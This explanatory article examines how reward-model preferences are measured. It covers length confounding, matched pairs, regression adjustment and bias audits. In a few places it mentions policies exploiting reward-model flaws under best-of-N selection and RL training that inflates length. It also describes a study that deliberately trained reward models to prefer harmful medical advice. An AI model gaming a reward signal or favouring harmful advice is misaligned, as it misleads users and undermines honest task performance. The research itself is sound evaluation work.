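# Measuring reward-model preferences with length matching and single-attribute tests, and what composite scores can hide

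## What a reward model scores and what counts as a preference

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers build reward models to train large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. Most people can pick which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. A reward model learns from many such choices to score answers that no person has read.

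Assistants are trained to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, so attributes that raise the score tend to become more common in the finished assistant's responses. If bulleted lists earn extra reward, the assistant will probably write a lot of them. Researchers therefore test which attributes of a response, such as length, warmth, hedging and formatting, raise or lower the score. The question of whether a reward model "prefers" warm answers is commonly read in three ways, which can give different results for the same model.

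### From pairs of responses to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method in its title, RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. Each item of preference data is a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer the chosen response, but developers usually discard that information and keep only which response was chosen.

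The reward model usually starts out as a language model itself. Developers add a small linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the end of the response and converts it into one number. They then fit the network to the annotators' choices by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

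P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. A margin of zero gives a 50% probability that people would prefer A. For a margin of 1.0, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.368 ≈ 0.73, so it predicts that people would prefer A about 73% of the time. A margin of 2.0 gives 88% and a margin of 3.0 gives 95%. The first point of margin adds 23 percentage points and the third adds only 7, which will matter for averaging.

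Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. A pair contributes 0.31 to the loss if the chosen response scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1.0 lower. Each update pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's, and pushes hardest where the current ranking is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

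*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four of the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in reward matters, and the pairs are independent of one another, with no annotator effects. Real preferences often violate these assumptions. The single-number assumption matters for attributes because an annotator who likes a warm tone and dislikes padding still makes one choice per pair, and the reward model fits one score to that choice. The score doesn't show how much the tone contributed, so finding out requires feeding responses to the model and seeing how the score changes.

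A trained reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm trains the language model to produce more responses like those that scored well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model is not changed. It writes N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses per prompt to study this kind of selection in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They note that a larger N makes the candidates more likely to include a correct answer, but also more likely to include one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. In their view, the real test of a reward model is the quality of the language model trained with it. Because that test requires training a new language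 model every time, evaluation has to rely mostly on checks of the reward model alone.

### Three meanings of "prefers"

A reward model only produces outputs, so "the model prefers attribute X" is shorthand for some calculation on those outputs. Three calculations are common.

1. The mean reward margin. Take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with more of X than the other, subtract the second reward from the first, and average over the pairs.
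2. The share of pairs won. Take the same pairs and count how often the response with more of X has the higher reward. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, call this the skew rate, and they compute it on counterfactual pairs, meaning two versions of a response that are supposed to differ in one attribute only.
3. The correlation between attribute and reward in existing data. Take responses that somebody has already collected, label each for X, and check whether the ones with X tend to have higher rewards. For a yes-or-no attribute this comes down to comparing two averages, the reward of responses that have X and the reward of those that lack it.

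The first two use identical data and can still contradict each other. Suppose a researcher has five pairs of answers, each with a warm version and a cool version, and the margins (warm minus cool) are these invented figures:

+0.1, +0.2, +0.3, +0.4, −3.0

The warm version wins four of the five pairs, a skew rate of 80%. The margins add up to −2.0, so their mean is −0.4. The model therefore prefers warmth by win count but coolness by average margin.

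Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and the better one depends on what the reward model is for. If a system only picks the higher-scoring of two responses, the size of the margin doesn't matter, and 80% is the relevant figure. But the usual reinforcement learning algorithms multiply each update by a measure of how good the response was, so a margin of −3.0 can affect training much more than one of +0.1. A third option is to convert each margin to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula before averaging. The five probabilities are then roughly 52%, 55%, 57%, 60% and 5%, with a mean of 46%. This still favors coolness, but only slightly, because the sigmoid flattens out and limits the effect of one extreme pair. A careful study would report both the count and the mean, and would examine the text of the fifth pair.

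The correlation can disagree with both for a different reason. It never compares two versions of the same response, and it may not even compare two responses to the same prompt.

### Why comparisons stay within one prompt

Bradley-Terry training uses only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the reward r(x, y) for prompt x and response y can therefore be shifted by any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The shift doesn't change the margins within a prompt, the training loss, the pairwise accuracy or the winner of any best-of-N selection, so training on pairs doesn't favor one value of c(x) over another. If an answer about cooking scores 4 and an answer about tax scores 1, the cooking answer may be better, or cooking prompts may add 3 points to any answer. For this reason, *From Approximation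 to Emergence* warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

These prompt-level differences are large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six open reward models to score responses from HelpSteer2, a public set of human-rated responses. Differences between prompts made up an estimated 34% to 64% of the variance in the models' scores, but about zero for the human ratings of the same responses. A researcher who pools all the responses and compares averages could therefore conclude that a model rewards warmth only because warm answers happen to cluster on prompts that score high anyway.

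The prompt-level part of the score evidently holds some information about which prompts received good answers. In a second experiment, on the older HelpSteer data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within every prompt unchanged. But when they then kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the mean human rating of the selection was lower than with raw scores for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt-level information is therefore useful for filtering a dataset, but it adds unwanted variation when measuring how an attribute affects the reward. Comparing responses within a prompt removes that variation.

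### Comparing one model with another

Raw margins are not directly comparable across reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 1.0 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, whatever the model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that the formula's fixed noise distribution determines the reward up to an additive constant, which cancels when two scores are subtracted. But not every reward model learns this way. Of the six models in *Poolwise*, three learned from pairs and three from numerical ratings. For its language model Llama 2, Meta changed the loss to require a wider margin where the human preference was stronger, then dropped the change for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. A model can also be overconfident, with margins wider than the human choices warrant.

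*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward will work. For example, doubling every score doubles every mean margin but doesn't change any ranking. So a mean margin of 5 in one model may be a weaker effect than a mean margin of 0.5 in another.

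Researchers therefore rescale scores before comparing models. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports standardised mean differences (Cohen's d), which express an effect in units of standard deviation. If the margin of 5 comes from a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 0.25. If the margin of 0.5 comes from a model with a standard deviation of 1, the effect is 0.5, twice as large. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) instead maps each model's lowest score in the dataset to 0 and its highest to 1. This method is simple, but it depends on the two most extreme scores, so a single outlier will compress all the other scores into a narrow range.

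*DARC* (2026) standardises scores within each prompt, subtracting the prompt's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. That suits a method that chooses among several candidates for one prompt. With only two responses per prompt, however, the standard deviation is proportional to the gap between their scores, so dividing by it leaves only the sign of the gap. Each of the five warm-and-cool margins above would become +1.41 or −1.41, and their mean would go from −0.4 to about +0.85, so the choice of units would reverse the finding. The share of pairs won avoids this problem because it depends only on the sign of each margin, which rescaling by a positive factor can't change.

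### Reward models and LLM judges

Many studies test LLM judges alongside reward models. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate responses or pick the better of two, with no separately trained reward output. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, ignore the order and length of the responses, explain its comparison briefly, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie.

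Bharadwaj and colleagues use "preference model" for both reward models and judges. A reward model maps a prompt and one response to a real number, while a judge maps a prompt and two responses to a choice. The choice doesn't include a margin, so a researcher can compute the share of pairs won but not a mean reward margin. Asking the judge to rate each response only partly solves this, because ratings can still tie. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate each response ten times with a single digit and took the mean, but 27% of the within-prompt pairs were tied for one judge and 36% for the other.

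A language model judge's choices also depend on the wording of its instructions, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have. Frick and colleagues gave reward models and judges the same pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to a question with a checkable solution. Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 68% of the time with the judging prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 59% of the time with an Alpaca prompt. The best reward model in the test reached 69%. The ranking of these 2024 systems is long out of date, but the prompt alone made a nine-point difference, which is a good reason to treat "this judge prefers X" as a statement about a model together with its instructions.

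### Confounders

The correlation in existing data takes the least work of the three measures because it needs no new text, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. A confounder is a property that varies with the attribute under study and also affects the reward, so its effect looks like the attribute's. Reber and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know how a reward model responds to positive sentiment, but whose negative reviews happen to contain more typos.

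Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but deducts 2 points from any review with typos. If 10 of 100 positive reviews and 60 of 100 negative reviews have typos, the average deduction is 0.2 points for the positive reviews and 1.2 for the negative ones. The positive reviews therefore score one point higher on average, and the researcher would report a marked preference for positive sentiment in a model that has none. Collecting more reviews from the same source would not help, because typos would still be more common in the negative ones. In real preference data, the most common confounder of this kind is length.

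## Response length as a confounder and as part of quality

Preference data slightly favour longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human-rated answers), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse response). The longer response was preferred in 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. Reward models trained on these datasets followed length much more closely. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 for the WebGPT model, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, so the model with the strongest correlation came from WebGPT, the dataset that favoured longer answers least.

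If a reward model favors longer responses, any attribute that tends to come with extra words will appear to raise the score. The usual remedy is to control for length, by matching or by regression. The effect this removes depends on why the attribute and length are correlated.

### Total effect and effect at fixed length

Suppose that the warm answers in a dataset are on average 100 words longer than the cool ones, and that a reward model adds 0.5 points for every 100 words and 0.2 points for warmth itself (these figures are invented). The warm answers then score 0.7 points higher on average. If they are longer only because a wordier language model happened to write them, rewriting a cool answer to be warm would leave its length unchanged and add 0.2 points. The 0.7-point gap therefore overstates the effect of warmth by 0.5 points, and controlling for length corrects this.

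If the attribute is detail instead of warmth and the figures stay the same, the extra length is a result of the attribute, because adding detail takes more words. Adding detail raises the reward by 0.7 points, 0.5 of them through the added length. Controlling for length again gives 0.2, but here it removes most of detail's effect on the reward.

In symbols, let the reward be r = aX + bL, where X is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if not, and L is the length. If adding the attribute lengthens the response by c words, then

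total effect = a + bc, and effect at fixed length = a.

For warmth, c is zero, so both effects are 0.2 and the raw difference of 0.7 matches neither. For detail, c is 100 words, so the two effects differ. A table of rewards, lengths and labels would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the researcher has to know how the text was produced, or edit some answers and see whether their length changes.

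The total effect is the change in reward when a writer adds the attribute and lets the response grow as needed. It is the better guide to what training will encourage, because a language model in training can write longer responses. The effect at fixed length is a better guide to what the reward model has learned, because it distinguishes a model that rewards detail from one that mostly rewards length.

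*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) illustrates the difference between length as a confounder and length as part of quality. A language model writes short patient descriptions from a structured account of the patient's thinking, and the study measures how much the structure improves ratings of the text. At nearly identical length, the improvement was still 0.72 standard deviations for the patient's coping strategies and 0.53 for negative appraisals, and controlling for length statistically left more than 90% of both effects. The effect on the patient's sense of threat collapsed under length matching. When the structure calls for threat, the model describes it more vividly and at greater length. The original improvement therefore depended on having room for that description, which doesn't make it spurious.

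### Training on length alone

The best-known evidence that reward models rely on length is from 2023 and concerns models that are now very old. Singhal and colleagues took versions of Llama-7B that could already follow instructions and trained them further by reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To see how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped responses by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards within each bin. Only 2% of the gain on WebGPT remained within bins, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

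They then threw the learned reward model away and used a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 156-token response earns a reward of 1 and a 78-token response earns 0.5, regardless of content. LLM judges compared the resulting systems with the model they were trained from. On WebGPT, the length-only system won 56% of comparisons and the system with a learned reward won 58%. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

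A further baseline makes it less likely that the reward models had learned only length and that the judges fell for it. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained system averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, too, the length-trained system wrote shorter responses than this baseline and won more often, so the judges were not simply favouring longer responses. The researchers suspect that the penalty for moving too far from the original model ruled out repetition and other easy filler, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptively. The experiment is strong evidence that the learned reward models of 2023 added little beyond a word count, but it doesn't establish that the extra words were empty, and Singhal and colleagues grant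 that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise.

### Desirability and information mass

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to explain what extra words contribute by splitting the quality of a response, as a given annotator sees it, into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the annotator accepts the response. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and is defined to be independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured as its conditional entropy given the instruction, and it generally grows with length. They assume that quality is proportional to the sum of the two.

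To test this, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write different versions of its answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, then judge each version against its ordinary answers. When they asked for biased, illogical or toxic answers while holding entropy roughly constant, the win rate fell well below 50%. Answers pasted three times, which tripled the word count without adding information, also lost. When they varied only the amount of information, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. They conclude that length raises the win rate mainly by carrying information.

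The repetition test is persuasive, at least for that judge, but the formula is weaker. It adds a probability to an entropy, and the experiments show that each part matters without testing whether their effects are additive. Entropy also can't separate useful information from useless. Long answers full of unrelated details lost despite having about as much information mass as the ordinary ones, so relevance has to count as desirability. But whether another paragraph is relevant depends on how much the reader wanted to know, so desirability is hard to keep independent of length.

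Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare the answers, once against the standard reference answers and once against references from the same 200-word range. Detailed answers won 62% of the human votes in the ordinary comparison and 56% at similar length. Concise answers won 11% and 30%. People thus liked detail either way, but about half of its lead over an even split depended on the longer text. (GPT-4 wrote new references for the second comparison, so the opponents changed along with the length.)

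The same experiment shows how easily the two effects get mixed up. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses regression to estimate how a contest would go without the influence of length. For the concise answers it was 35%, which Hu and colleagues count as a 24-point error because the human win rate was 11%. But people were comparing answers of unequal length in that contest. When the lengths were similar, the human win rate was 30%, so the like-for-like error is about 6 points. For a third set of answers, which GPT-4 wrote under instructions to be detailed, relevant and logical, the error shrinks from 17 points to 10. The regression is still inaccurate, but much of its apparent error comes from comparing an estimate that removes the effect of length with a human win rate that includes it.

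### Reward models since 2023

Hu and colleagues also scored the answers with ten reward models commonly used in 2024. All ten ranked detailed answers above ordinary ones and ordinary ones above concise ones. The average scores were 4.09, 3.23 and 1.16, so scores rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed. These averages are rough because the ten models use different scales.

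Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a similar curve by fitting it directly. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, together with a small network that predicts a response's reward from its length alone. Reward rose steeply with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones. A single figure for points per hundred words, like the 0.5 above, will therefore be too low for short responses and too high for long ones.

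Attempts to remove length bias can overshoot. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained reward models on WebGPT with two existing remedies. One balances the training pairs by length, and the other, ODIN, gives the model separate outputs for length and quality. The correlation between reward and length was 0.51 in the ordinary model, −0.11 with balancing and −0.07 with ODIN. On pairs where people had chosen the longer response, the ordinary model was wrong 19% of the time, compared with 44% with balancing and 45% with ODIN. A language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote responses averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before training.

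Both teams tested reward models they had trained themselves, not the ones developers now release, so their results show the effects of particular training methods.

### Shortcut or part of quality

Bu and colleagues argue that length is a legitimate part of quality whose importance depends on the prompt. Someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct answer, while an open-ended request for an explanation may need several paragraphs. Their reward model computes separate scores for length and quality, and a third component sets the weight on length according to the prompt. The full model predicted 63.2% of human choices correctly, compared with 62.2% for the ordinary model. Balancing and ODIN, which remove length as a factor for every prompt, scored 59.1% and 57.9%.

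Zhao and colleagues argue that human raters favor longer responses more than they should, and that reward models use length as a shortcut. Their correction for length lowered accuracy on pairs where people had chosen the longer response and raised it on the rest. They don't regard the drop as a loss of ability, because a program that only counted words would get all of those pairs right. Such pairs made up 58% of their test set, so favoring longer responses can raise a model's overall accuracy even if it ignores their content.

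The two papers interpret the same kind of drop differently, one as damage and the other as success. Accuracy on those pairs can't show which interpretation is right, since people may have chosen a longer response for what the extra words contained. Overall accuracy is better evidence, and it favors Bu and colleagues, since it shows that length helps predict what people choose. But it only measures agreement with the annotators, so if they tend to prefer padded responses, an accurate reward model will score those responses higher too.

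The answer probably also varies with the data. Length was dispensable in the Stack pairs. When Singhal and colleagues balanced them by length, the resulting system beat their standard one in 57% of comparisons, with much shorter responses (148 tokens against 257). When they balanced WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance, because length was almost all the model had learned from that dataset.

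Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, argue that evidence cannot settle part of this dispute. They trained models to predict which stories, jokes, papers and other texts people reward, and had to decide which predictive features were spurious. Comparing texts within the same length band can show whether a feature predicts anything apart from length, but no test can show whether length is itself part of what readers value. Spangher and colleagues call that "a decision about the construct", the thing the researcher has set out to measure, and they want it on record where others can challenge it. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) makes a similar point about economics, where choosing one scoring rubric over another may mean choosing a different thing to measure.

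They also warn that controlling for length changes what is being measured, and that statistical adjustment can remove real quality along with the bias, since "a longer story can be better and longer". They therefore treat their adjusted accuracy figures as lower bounds. The same caution applies to a reward model's apparent preference for detail. If the effect shrinks after adjustment, the lost part may have been bias or the value of the detail.

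### A six-word hedge and a two-hundred-word example

The decision matters more when the attribute needs more words. Suppose that adding the hedge "though this may vary by region" to a 150-word answer about tenancy law lowers the reward by 0.40. At the invented rate of 0.5 points per 100 words, the six extra words are worth 0.03, so the effect at fixed length is −0.43. That difference is too small to change anyone's conclusion. It can matter for very short answers, though. Adding six words to the one-word answer "Canberra" makes it seven times as long, in the range where Zhao and colleagues found the steepest rise.

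Length can still bias a study of hedging that uses existing text. Suppose the hedged answers in a dataset are 86 words longer than the unhedged ones because cautious writers also explain more. The extra length adds 0.43 points to their score, which exactly cancels the penalty for hedging, so hedging appears to have no effect. Only six of the extra words are the hedge itself and the other 80 are added explanation, so controlling for length is right here.

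The effect of a worked example is harder to separate from the effect of length. Suppose adding 200 words of arithmetic to a 150-word explanation of compound interest raises the reward by 1.2 points. At the same rate of 0.5 points per 100 words, length accounts for 1.0 point and the example itself for 0.2, though length accounts for less if the curve has already flattened by 150 words. One researcher could cite the 1.2 points and report that the reward model strongly favors worked examples, while another could cite the 0.2 and report that it barely favors them.

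It isn't clear what fixed length would mean here. A researcher can't cut 200 words from a 150-word explanation to make room for the example, so they have to lengthen the version without it. If they add repetition, the version with the example will probably win easily, given how badly repeated text did with GPT-4 as the judge. If they add 200 words of further explanation, the version with the example may lose. These comparisons can give different effects "at fixed length", so a researcher who reports one has to say what text they added.

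For the worked example, the total effect is the more natural main figure to report, because adding the example necessarily adds words. It should still be broken down by prompt, because a student who asked how compound interest works may want all 350 words, while someone who asked only for the formula probably doesn't.

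## Holding length constant by matching and by statistical adjustment

Researchers can hold length constant by matching responses before scoring or by adjusting the scores afterwards. In length matching, they write or select responses of equal length and score only those. In statistical adjustment, they score responses of any length, estimate how much of the reward is due to extra length, and subtract that amount. Matching needs fewer assumptions about how reward depends on length, but it alters or discards text. Adjustment keeps all the text, but any error in the estimate carries over into the result.

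### Writing both responses to a set length

The simplest matching method gives the writer, usually a language model, one length target for both versions. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, built matched pairs to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful examples from one field makes it behave badly in others. They trained reward models to prefer harmful medical or financial advice over sound advice. If the harmful answers had also been shorter or more confident, the reward models could have learned to prefer brevity or confidence instead. To prevent this, they set the length and the density of hedging for each batch independently of which answers were harmful. They also had the language model write the sound answers in a separate pass, so that it wouldn't phrase them as corrections, and told it not to say "see a doctor" where a direct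 answer was safe.

After training on 1,000 medical pairs, one of the reward models preferred the harmful answer in 87.6% of 799 new pairs, up from 0%. The design balanced length and hedging, so neither is likely to explain the increase.

The study's control experiment shows what can go wrong without that balance. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the reward model learned to prefer the politer one. In Puri and Prakash's printed example, about headaches at work, the polite answer has 46 words and hardly any hedges. The other has 60 words, about seven hedges ("might", "in many cases", "generally") and two possible causes that the polite answer leaves out. The two answers therefore differ in length, hedging and detail as well as politeness. Puri and Prakash note that the polite answers in the control set tend to be less specific.

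Before training, the reward model chose the polite answer in 40% of the control pairs. It could have been nearly indifferent to politeness, or it could have rewarded politeness and penalised vagueness. The imbalance may have affected the main result too. The reward model trained on the control pairs still preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, and Puri and Prakash suspect this is because the harmful answers were more reassuring. A table of the average number of tokens and hedges on each side of the pairs is a quick way to catch some of these imbalances before scoring, though it won't reveal a difference in specificity.

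Writing to a target length also changes how dense the text is. Suppose a 100-word answer makes ten points. If the writer pads it to 150 words without adding anything, it makes fewer than seven points per 100 words. Comparing it with an unpadded 150-word answer holds length constant but introduces a difference in density, which the reward model may well penalise. Cutting the longer answer to 100 words causes the opposite problem. (A language model that pads or cuts text may also change its tone or content, which is a problem for any rewriting method.)

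### Same content at different lengths, different content at similar length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use two types of pairs. In a content-fixed pair, both responses have the same meaning but different lengths. To make these pairs, they had GPT-4o-mini lengthen responses with filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences, or shorten them by removing such material. In a length-fixed pair, the responses have similar lengths but differ in content, for example because the language model removed details or substituted other information. Lengths count as similar if both responses fall into the same length bin, out of five that each hold about a fifth of all responses.

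They use the content-fixed pairs to diagnose length bias. If a reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B, they rescore the pair with a shortened A or a lengthened B. If the preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they count the original pair as length-biased. This happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%. They sampled only pairs whose preferred response was longer, so the figure doesn't estimate how common length bias is in ordinary preference data.

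The diagnosis also assumes that the edits changed only length. A classifier checked whether each edit had worked as intended and rejected only about 1% of the length-fixed pairs and even fewer of the content-fixed ones. Either the edits were very clean or the check was lenient. The content-fixed edits were allowed to change the format, so some of the reversals may be reactions to formatting.

Kim and colleagues then trained reward models on about 412,000 edited pairs of both types, teaching them to choose the better content when length didn't indicate which response was better. They tested the models on human choices in which people had preferred a much shorter response. The baseline reward model agreed with people 25% of the time, and the two fully retrained models agreed 49% and 51% of the time. This is a large reduction in length bias, but random guessing would also score 50%. On RewardBench,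 a benchmark that asks for the better of two responses, these two models scored 51% and 49% overall, no better than chance. A reward model can evidently lose its preference for length without getting much better at judging content.

### Selecting pairs and comparing within bands

Researchers can match lengths without editing the text by keeping only existing pairs whose lengths differ by no more than a set tolerance, such as 10%. That tolerance allows a gap of up to 20 tokens for a 200-token response and up to 100 tokens for a 1,000-token response. If each token adds 0.01 points to the score, a 100-token gap adds a full point, which could easily exceed the effect of the attribute being tested.

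A tolerance limits the size of the length gap but not its direction. If the warm response is 15 tokens longer in nearly every remaining pair, length still adds about 0.15 points to the apparent effect of warmth. Researchers should therefore report the average signed difference in length, which ought to be close to zero. Rules that limit the gap in only one direction are riskier. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) cites a finding that requiring the preferred response to be no longer than the rejected one reverses the length confounder in RewardBench instead of removing it.

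The pairs that pass the length filter may also differ from the full set. Suppose half of 1,000 pairs are about personal advice and half are about facts, and warmth adds 0.4 points on advice and 0.1 on facts. The average effect is 0.25. Warm advice tends to run long, so perhaps only 200 pairs pass the 10% test, 160 of them about facts. Their average effect is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, which is correct for the matched pairs but too low for the full set. Reweighting the matched pairs to restore the original mix of topics would fix this, if the researcher knows that the mix of topics is what changed.

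Comparing within length bands keeps more of the data. The researcher sorts responses into bands by length, compares those with and without the attribute inside each band, and averages the results. Singhal and colleagues used bands only 20 tokens wide. Wider bands control length less well. If the warm responses in a band of 100 to 200 tokens average 165 tokens and the cool ones 140, the 25-token gap still accounts for 0.25 points at the same rate. Narrower bands reduce the gap but contain fewer responses. If a band mixes responses to different prompts, differences in reward between prompts also affect the comparison.

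### Tokens, words or characters

Responses matched on one unit of length can still differ on another. A hedge such as "it may be that" is made of short, common words, while a drug name is a single word that the model may read as several tokens. If one response hedges and the other names drugs, they will probably differ in tokens and characters even when their word counts match.

There is no standard unit for measuring length. Kim and colleagues count tokens, while Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, count characters. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, match sentences by words and then by characters, but use tokens in their regressions. Tokens are closest to what the reward model processes, but different models split the same text differently, so a pair matched for one model may not be matched for another. Words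 are easier to interpret and don't depend on the model. A researcher can match on one unit and check that the result holds with the others.

### Regression on the length difference

Adjustment usually starts with a regression. For each pair, the researcher records the reward margin and the difference in length, then fits

margin = b0 + b1 × (length difference).

The slope b1 is the reward per extra token, and the intercept b0 is the expected margin between responses of equal length.

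Adjusting for length can reverse a finding. Suppose warm responses score 0.30 points higher than cool ones on average and are 60 tokens longer, and the slope is 0.01 points per token. The extra length accounts for 60 × 0.01 = 0.60 points, so the margin at equal length is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. The raw preference for warmth becomes an equally large preference against it.

The adjusted margin changes from positive to negative when the slope exceeds 0.005, so an estimate of 0.01 with a wide margin of error wouldn't establish its sign.

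The calculation also assumes that the relationship is linear, so that 60 extra tokens change the score by the same amount whether they lengthen a response from 40 tokens to 100 or from 400 to 460. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve that flattens as responses get longer, which violates this assumption. If the slope is 0.01 on average but only 0.002 in the range where these warm and cool responses lie, the correction should be 0.12, and the adjusted margin is +0.18. The regression also assumes that an extra token has the same effect on every prompt, and in warm responses as in cool ones.

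When the outcome is a win or a loss, the same idea takes the form

logit P = b0 + b1 × (length difference),

where P is the probability that the response with the attribute wins and logit P is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)). With b0 = −0.4 and b1 = 0.02, a response that is 60 tokens longer has log-odds of 0.8 and wins 69% of the time. At equal length the log-odds are −0.4, and it wins 40%. An even contest has log-odds of zero.

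The intercept is most trustworthy if the data include pairs of nearly equal length. If the warm response is always 40 to 80 tokens longer, no pair has a length difference near zero, and the intercept comes from extending a straight line beyond the data.

### A length check on an audit of social bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez used matching and regression to check an audit of social bias in reward models. One of their tests gives a reward model an opening sentence and two continuations, one that follows from the opening but repeats a stereotype and one that is irrelevant. The stereotypical continuations averaged 8.4 words and the irrelevant ones 6.6, so a model that preferred the stereotypical ones could have been preferring longer text.

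They first fitted the logit regression to each of five reward models and used it to estimate the score at equal length. Across this test and a second test with anti-stereotypical continuations, the adjusted log-odds differed from the raw ones by at most 0.11. They then replaced each irrelevant sentence with one from another item, matched in length to the stereotypical sentence. At least 98% of the matches were exact, and the average difference was at most 0.05 words.

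For the reward model Skywork-8B, the stereotypical continuation won 87% of pairs in the raw data, 87% after regression and 90% after matching. InternLM2-7B was the only model of the five to favour the irrelevant sentence, which won 56%, 58% and 58%, respectively. Length therefore doesn't explain either preference. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. Matching also used different sentences, which may be why the preferences came out slightly stronger.

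In another of their tests, on which of two situations is more pleasant, all five models favoured the longer description, by 0.07 to 0.14 log-odds per token. At the top of that range, ten extra tokens would raise a description's chance of being preferred from 50% to 80%. Despite this strong preference, adjusting for length changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.03, because the lengths were already balanced, with the two descriptions averaging 14.4 and 14.7 words.

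### When length and the attribute cannot be separated

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also test gender bias with sentences that are identical apart from a pronoun, such as "he", "she" or "they". Changing the pronoun changes the length by the same amount every time, so they conclude that length is not separable from the pronoun in this test. If the length difference is k in every pair, the regression becomes

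logit P = b0 + b1 × k.

The data determine only the sum on the right. With k = 1 and a sum of 0.4, the pronoun could be worth 0.4 and length nothing, or each could be worth 0.2. More pairs of the same kind won't separate the two effects. The researcher needs pairs in which length varies while the pronoun stays the same, or a value of b1 from elsewhere. If k is zero, length needs no correction. Here k is zero if length is counted in tokens, because all versions of a sentence have the same token count, but not if it is counted in characters, because "she" is one letter longer than "he".

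Matching token counts did not control for verb changes, which accounted for part of the models' apparent preference about gendered language. In 34 of the 240 sentences, changing the pronoun to "they" also changed "was" to "were". Skywork-8B preferred the "they" version to the "she" version in 76% of these pairs but in only 54% of the rest. The figures were 71% and 50% for ArmoRM-8B, and 59% and 38% for INF-ORM-70B.

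### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, introduced in 2024, is a well-known example of regression adjustment. The regression includes the difference in length between a system's answers and a reference system's answers, and the adjusted win rate is the regression's prediction when that difference is zero.

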